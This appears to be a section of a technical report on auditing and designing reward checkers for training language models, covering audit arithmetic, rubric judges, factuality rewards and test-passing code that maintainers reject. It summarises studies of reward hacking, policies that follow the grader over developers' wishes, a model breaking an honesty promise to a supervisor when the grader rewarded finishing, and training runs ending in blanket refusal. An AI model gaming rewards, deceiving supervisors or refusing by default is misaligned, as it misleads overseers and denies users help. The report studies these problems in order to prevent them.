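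### How many accepted answers to audit

A list of known faults will never be complete, so a team also needs to audit a random sample of the answers the checker accepts. The auditors need reference answers or enough time to determine whether each answer is correct.

If a share $e$ of accepted answers is wrong, the chance that a random sample of $n$ contains no errors is $(1-e)^n$. To be 95% sure that the error rate is below 1%, a team needs a sample so large that an error rate of 1% would produce a clean result at most 5% of the time:

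$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

A team needs 299 audits without a single error to be 95% confident that a checker's error rate is below 1%, and 2,995 to be equally confident that it is below 0.1%. If the team wants to allow for one error, it needs 473 audits to support the 1% claim, and it should choose that number in advance. If it audits 299, finds one error and then extends the sample to 473, its confidence falls to about 92%.

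A checker can be poor even when few of the answers it accepts are wrong. Suppose the policy is right 90% of the time and the checker never rejects a right answer. If 1% of accepted answers are wrong, the checker is accepting about 9% of all wrong answers. To estimate J, the team needs to sample rejected answers as well as accepted ones, so that it can calculate both error rates.

A clean audit also can't rule out a rare fault that training will make common. If 0.1% of accepted answers contain a pattern that fools the checker, a random sample of 299 has a 74% chance of including none of them. Random audits measure how common errors are now, but fuzzing and exposure are better at finding rare ones that could become common.

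### Repeating the audit as the policy changes

The policy's answers change throughout training, so the checker's error rates can change even if the checker itself does not. In the arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the checker that accepted near misses was passing almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Audits only at the start and end would not have shown when training stopped helping.

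Small, frequent audits are enough to catch a change that large. If 10% of accepted answers are wrong, a random sample of 30 will contain at least one error 96% of the time. A team could audit 30 accepted answers every ten or twenty steps and repeat the full audit of 299 before relying on the finished model. The samples should come from the policy's latest answers and include hard questions, where exploits are most likely to begin.

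A second check that plays no part in training is also useful. Plesner and colleagues trained one policy on the verdicts of a four-billion-parameter judge, which predicted whether programs would pass their tests. The judge's scores kept rising, but the score from running the tests on validation problems peaked at 70.4 after 39 steps and ended at 65.2. As in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, only a separate measure showed the decline. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the final test score was 86.9, although both judges recognised more than 90% of correct programs.

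If an audit finds a new pattern of accepted errors, the team should pause training, repair the checker and return to a version of the policy saved before the pattern spread. Using a better checker occasionally may not be enough. Egashira and colleagues found that using a perfect checker on every tenth step largely rescued the runs that had levelled off, but preventing the "python" collapse required using one on every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept the rewarded habit alongside correct work.

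### When the policy follows the grader

Audits look for wrong answers, so they can miss a policy that has learned to do whatever its grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a policy can give right answers and look the same as one that follows the developers' wishes.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate the two. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set, the grader preferred one way of writing code and users or OpenAI's leadership preferred another. The other set reversed these preferences. If a model switches style whenever the grader's supposed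 preference switches, it is following the grader.

Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones. When the documents instead described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, the models' choices changed comparatively little over the run. In another test, the model had to choose between finishing a task and keeping a promise to be honest with a supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if they said it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

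Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it correctly identified whom each model was following. But the trend in o3 varied between tests, and the documents may have favoured one party in ways the team didn't notice. The results come from a single training run without safety training, so they don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

If audit results feed back into training, the auditors become part of the grader, and a policy that follows its grader will learn to satisfy them too. A team should therefore keep some audits out of training altogether, and include cases where the checker would reward an answer the developers don't want.

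## Handling questions that have no exact check

An audit can check whether answers are right, but most requests also ask for things that nobody can mark right or wrong. Suppose someone writes to an assistant: "My father takes warfarin and his knee hurts. Can he take ibuprofen? Please explain in under 150 words, so that he understands." Warfarin slows blood clotting, and taking ibuprofen with it raises the risk of serious bleeding. An auditor can use a drug reference to check whether the answer gets that right, but not whether the father will find it clear.

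A team can split a request like this by listing what a good answer has to do, then asking what evidence would show that an answer had failed at each item:

| What a good answer does | How to find out whether it does |
|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen and warfarin together raise the risk of bleeding | Compare it with a drug reference |
| Says nothing false about other painkillers | Break the answer into claims and look each one up |
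| Stays under 150 words | Count them with a program |
| Uses words the father understands | Ask him, or people like him |
| Reassures him without playing down the risk | Ask readers about the reassurance and a clinician about the risk |

A grader has to check for both false claims and the warning. "Ask your pharmacist" contains no false claims but leaves out the warning, and an answer can include the warning and then recommend aspirin, which also raises the risk of bleeding.

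### Adding the marks or setting a threshold

Let $q$ be a preference model's score for an answer, and let $c$ be 1 if the answer passes every factual check and 0 if it fails any. The obvious way to combine them is a weighted sum, $q + wc$. Here are some invented scores, with $w = 1$:

| Answer | $q$ | $c$ | Sum | With a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns against ibuprofen in one curt sentence | 1.0 | 1 | 2.0 | Allowed, 1.0 |
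| Warns against it and explains why in everyday words | 1.4 | 1 | 2.4 | **Chosen, 1.4** |
| Warmly says that ibuprofen is fine if he takes it with food | 2.5 | 0 | **Chosen, 2.5** | Rejected |

The dangerous answer has the highest sum because its advantage in style is larger than the point it loses for being wrong. Applying a threshold first removes that answer, so $q$ is used only to choose between the two correct ones.

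In the sum, $w$ is the number of points an answer loses for being false. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a lead of one point means that 73% of people would prefer the leading answer, so with $w = 1$ a false answer outscores the correct one if more than 73% of people would prefer it. Raising $w$ to 3 raises that threshold to 95%. This helps with ordinary answers, but best-of-N and training both favour answers with unusually high $q$, and unless $q$ has a ceiling, some false answers will score high enough on $q$ to outweigh any fixed $w$.

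For training, a team can rescale $q$ to lie between 0 and 1 within each group of answers to the same prompt, and use the reward

$$R = c\,(1 + q)$$

A wrong answer then earns 0 and a right one earns between 1 and 2. A sum of the same rescaled $q$ and correctness, with a weight above 1 on correctness, would also rank every right answer above every wrong one, but it would still reward wrong answers for polish. If every answer in a GRPO group is wrong, the sum makes the best-written one more likely, while the threshold leaves the policy unchanged.

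Giving partial marks for correctness brings the problem back. If $c$ is the share of an answer's ten claims that are true, telling the father that ibuprofen is safe lowers $c$ by only 0.1. An error that could hurt someone therefore needs its own pass-or-fail check, while lesser errors, such as a wrong date for a study, can go into the sum.

A threshold also makes the check's mistakes final. If the check rejects 20% of right answers, those answers stay rejected however clear they are, so a team with a very inaccurate check may do better to use it as a heavily weighted vote. If no answer passes, the system should report that it has no reliable answer or refer the question to a person, instead of showing the rejected answer that people would like most.

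### A preference score with checks added

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, built a scorer called RewardAgent that uses the weighted sum:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda\, r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) + \sum_{i \in A_x} w_i\, a_i(x,y)$$

Here $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the score from a preference model, ArmoRM, and each $a_i$ is the result of a check. A language model selects the checks, $A_x$, to run for each request. The factual check finds the facts on which two answers differ, gathers evidence about those facts and scores each answer. The instruction check extracts requirements such as a word limit, writes a short Python program for each one and runs it.

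Using GPT-4o mini for this work, RewardAgent picked the better answer 72.5% of the time on average across three benchmarks, compared with 56.5% for ArmoRM alone. On RM-Bench's hard chat pairs, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, accuracy rose from 34.6% to 60.2%. The procedure mattered more than adding a second model's judgment. When Peng and colleagues replaced the factual check with a single score from the same language model, accuracy on the RM-Bench chat pairs, normal and hard together, fell from 73.1% to 54.0%.

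They also used the scores to choose training pairs for a seven-billion-parameter policy. It had scored 54.8% on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. Training on ArmoRM's choices lowered that to 51.6%, while training on RewardAgent's choices, with smaller open models running the checks, raised it to 55.3%, so the checks mostly prevented a loss. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, both policies improved, RewardAgent's by 9.0 points and ArmoRM's by 4.9. They improved by about the same amount as each other on a benchmark of chat quality.

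RewardAgent sets every weight to 1.0, so style can still outweigh the factual check if two answers' preference scores differ by more than a point. The factual check covers only the differences between two answers, so it misses errors they share, and a team couldn't use it as a threshold for a single answer. By default, the evidence comes from the language model's memory. Adding Google searches lowered the overall result slightly, to 70.3%, perhaps because the search results were noisy.

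A system that chooses the wrong check can lose the benefit of a good one. When Llama3-8B ran the factual check, RewardAgent scored 52.9% on JudgeBench's knowledge questions, barely above ArmoRM's 51.9%. Forcing RewardAgent to run the factual check on every question raised its score to 73.1%.

### Rewards that count supported claims

To score a long answer, a scorer can extract the factual claims, search for evidence on each one and count how many claims the evidence supports. If $S$ of $T$ claims have support, the answer's precision is $S/T$. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five methods for training models to be more factual and tested them on the same eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Some of these methods use counts like the ones above.

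One of the five, FactGRPO, bases its reward mainly on

$$\frac{S}{1+T}$$

The 1 prevents division by zero when an answer makes no claims, but it also makes longer answers score higher at the same precision. Suppose the father's question gets one of these answers:

| Answer | $T$ | $S$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four relevant claims, all true | 4 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Four relevant claims, one false | 4 | 3 | 0.60 |
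| The same four, plus six true claims about warfarin's history as rat poison | 10 | 9 | 0.82 |

Six true but irrelevant claims more than offset the false one. FactGRPO's full reward includes a relevance score from a language model, but Amatya and colleagues found that this score contributed little. In their test, 36% of the FactGRPO model's biographies contained true claims that didn't address the prompt.

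That figure is weaker evidence of reward hacking than it looks, because the share of biographies with such claims ranged from 36% to 46% across the methods that gave long answers, which puts FactGRPO at the bottom of the range. The formula clearly rewards padding, but this experiment, which used about a tenth of the original amount of training, doesn't show that the formula caused any.

FAITH, another of the five methods, has the opposite fault. It trains on short reference answers from question-answering sets and gives full reward to any reply that appears inside the reference answer, even a fragment. When asked for biographies, the trained model wrote very brief replies with an average of 0.6 claims, of which 0.4 were supported. This gave it the highest precision of any model tested, 37%, although the biographies contained almost no information. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA was 17%, compared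 with 42% for the untrained model.

Setting a target number of claims, $K$, and combining precision with $\min(1, S/K)$, where $S$ is the number of supported claims, can discourage both habits. With $K = 20$, FAITH's 0.4 supported claims give $\min(1, S/K)$ a value of 2%, and supported claims beyond the twentieth don't raise it. Irrelevant claims still count unless they are removed first. Removing them lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on general instructions.

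None of the five methods was substantially more factual than the untrained model on these tests. Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once, on one small model and with less computation than the original developers used, so a larger trial might show better results. The measurement is also rough. A true claim counts the same as a false one if the search finds no evidence for it, and checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search lowered precision by about 20 points. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. Among the claims on which they agreed, the automatic check was correct for 97% of those it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected.

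### Rubrics marked by a judge

A rubric lists what an answer to one particular prompt should contain, with a weight for each criterion. A language model judges whether the answer meets each one, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets. If $g_k$ is 1 when the judge says the answer meets criterion $k$, and every weight $w_k$ is positive, then

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

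This is also a sum, so an answer that got the father's ibuprofen question wrong but met the other nine of ten equally weighted criteria would earn 0.9.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate two ways a rubric-based reward can mislead. The judge may mark a criterion as met when it isn't, or the rubric may leave out something that matters. They trained a seven-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o mini) and once with a strong one (gpt-oss-120b). Three leading models then marked the same answers against the same rubrics, so any gap between their marks and the training judge's came from how the judges applied the criteria.

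Every 25 training steps, the team calculated the weighted share of the policy's newly credited criteria that all three reference models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The false credits came from three kinds of mistake, in roughly equal proportions. The judge credited an answer that covered only some parts of a criterion, inferred a claim the answer never made, or accepted a related idea in place of the right one. Splitting a criterion such as "warns about bleeding and names a safer painkiller" into two can avoid the first mistake.

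Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities converge as the policy learns the rubric. In every main run, they were closest within 100 steps of the peak in the reference models' scores. A developer could use this to decide when to stop training, but only by the rubric's standard, because the reference models were using the rubric too.

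To find out what the rubrics left out, the team had the three reference models compare the policy's answers from before and after it was trained with the strong judge. The reference models chose the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of medical prompts when they had the rubric, but chose the original model's answer on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points after training, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

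This may be because criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require a claim to be true or something to be absent carried only 8.6%. An expert can list the facts that an answer about warfarin should include, but can't list every false or irrelevant thing it might contain. As training went on, the answers got longer and contained more incorrect claims.

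Language models made all these judgements, and they may share biases or miss the same errors. The link between the weights and the decline is only a correlation, since nobody retrained the policy on rebalanced rubrics. Still, the same three models reversed their preference when they judged without the rubric, which is hard to explain if the rubric had captured the qualities they otherwise favored.

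Several other groups are trying to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that a fixed template earns reward less reliably. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses deterministic checks where possible and, for the remaining criteria, shows the judge only the context it needs. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in a judge to study how a policy finds them, and lists sycophancy, self-praise and wordiness among the common exploits. Dropping criteria or scoring them more accurately doesn't add missing ones. For a medical answer, a more direct fix is to make dangerous errors grounds for rejection instead of including them in the weighted sum.

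### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to merge

A team can mistake a pleasing or thorough answer for a correct one. It can also make the opposite mistake and assume that an answer has everything people want because it passed a correctness check. Software offers the best measurements of this second mistake because open-source projects have both automatic tests and maintainers, who decide whether to merge a change.

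METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave 18 real tasks from two large projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet (*Research Update*, 2025). The agent's code passed the project developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 submissions by hand and found none ready to merge, including four that had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, and one lacked core functionality, a gap the developers' tests should have caught. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing submission, on tasks that had taken the original developers 1.3 hours.

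Four submissions is a very small sample, and the reviewers weren't the projects' maintainers. METR (2026) addressed both problems in March with a larger study based on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real bugs described earlier. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Nearly all of the changes had passed the tests.

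The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them, so a rejection is partly a matter of taste or chance. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's merge rate by 68%, which would turn a rate of 34% into 50%. After the adjustment, merge rates were still about 24 points below test scores on average, compared with 35 points before it, and maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

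The adjustment is uncertain. With 47 changes, the 95% margin around 68% is about 13 points either way, so the adjusted rate of 50% in the example could be anywhere from 42% to 62%. The size of the gap varies across that range, but there is a gap throughout.

The maintainers' reasons show that the gap has two parts. Some changes didn't fix the bug or broke other code, so the tests had accepted wrong answers. Others worked, but the code was too long or ignored the project's conventions. Better tests would catch only the broken changes.

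METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would usually revise a change after review, and better instructions might have fixed many of the style complaints. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's latest capability update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The 24 points therefore shouldn't serve as an estimate for current models.

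Some evidence suggests that a gap remains. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports on SWE-CoWork, a benchmark that places agents in a simulated company where 26 colleagues hold scattered and sometimes conflicting requirements. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra passed about 63% of the tests that show whether a change works, but fully completed fewer than 8% of the 101 assignments. Part of that difference could be arithmetic. An agent with a 63% chance of meeting each of six independent requirements would meet all six only 6% of the time.

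A scorer that reads only the code can't assess everything maintainers want, such as whether anyone will look after a change once it is merged. Roy (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about changes written by AI. They didn't reject such changes on principle, but they wanted a limited scope, a rationale that fitted the project, evidence beyond the automatic tests, a contributor who would answer questions and someone who would maintain the code after merging.

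### Marking that rewards guessing

A check can judge every answer correctly and still encourage bad ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) makes this argument. Most of the influential benchmarks it examines give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has probability $p$ of being right, a guess earns $p$ points on average and admitting ignorance earns 0, so guessing is the better policy even when $p$ is 1%.

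They propose subtracting points for errors and stating the penalty in the question. The rule worked out earlier for submitting a program then applies to any answer: with a penalty of $k$, the model should answer only if its probability of being right, $p$, is greater than $k/(1+k)$. The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. Suppose a model is 30% sure of the largest safe dose of a drug. Under right-or-wrong marking, guessing scores 0.3 on average. With a penalty of 3, guessing scores $0.3 - 3 \times 0.7 = -1.8$, so the model does better to say that it doesn't know, which scores 0.

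Results that OpenAI published alongside the paper show how much the marking scheme matters. On SimpleQA's factual questions, the older model o4-mini answered 24% correctly, got 75% wrong and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. o4-mini is slightly better on accuracy alone, but with a penalty of one point per error, it scores −51 per hundred questions and the newer model scores −4.

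Rewarding caution can also teach a model to refuse everything. KnowRL, another of the methods that Amatya and colleagues tested, gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. If $p$ is the chance of being right, answering is worth $3p - 1$ on average, which beats declining only if $p$ is above two thirds. Several of their KnowRL training runs ended with the model refusing every question. The version that KnowRL's developers had released declined most SimpleQA questions, and its published score rose partly because the metric left refusals out. A small model that knows about 3% of the answers probably should decline most of these questions, but a single percentage doesn't show whether it did, so a results table should give the shares of right, wrong and declined answers separately.

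A right answer can also leave people without the understanding they wanted. In a September 2026 statement, Fields Medal winners accepted that AI can now solve major problems but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. A proof checker can confirm a proof millions of lines long without helping anyone see why the theorem is true. The same gap appeared on a small scale when Wen and colleagues trained a model on true correctness and its explanations remained unconvincing.

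### Where a preference model is the right instrument

Some of these missing qualities are matters of taste, and for those a preference model measures the right thing. If two explanations of the warfarin risk are both accurate, patients are the judges of which is clearer to them, and no reference answer could prove them wrong. The same is true of the tone of an apology, the title of a talk or the readability of working code.

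The raters then have to be the people whose taste counts. A model trained on votes from a public chat site has learned little about what the maintainers of a particular project will merge. Training it on their own decisions would work better, but it still couldn't predict each decision reliably, since maintainers accepted only 68% of changes that their projects had already merged.

Understanding is harder to check, because people can feel that they understand an explanation when they don't. Their preferences show which explanation felt clear. To find out whether readers understood it, a team can ask them a new question that depends on it, such as whether the father may take naproxen, a painkiller that carries the same risk. That question has a right answer, so the team can check this part of the explanation's quality without relying on preferences.

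To collect labels for the rest, a team can show raters pairs of answers that have both passed the factual checks, and ask only about clarity, tone or style. A persuasive error can then win a comparison only if the checks missed it, so the preference model learns much less from mistakes that its raters failed to notice. In use, the model should still come after the factual checks, because it was trained to compare correct answers and never learned to score wrong ones lower.
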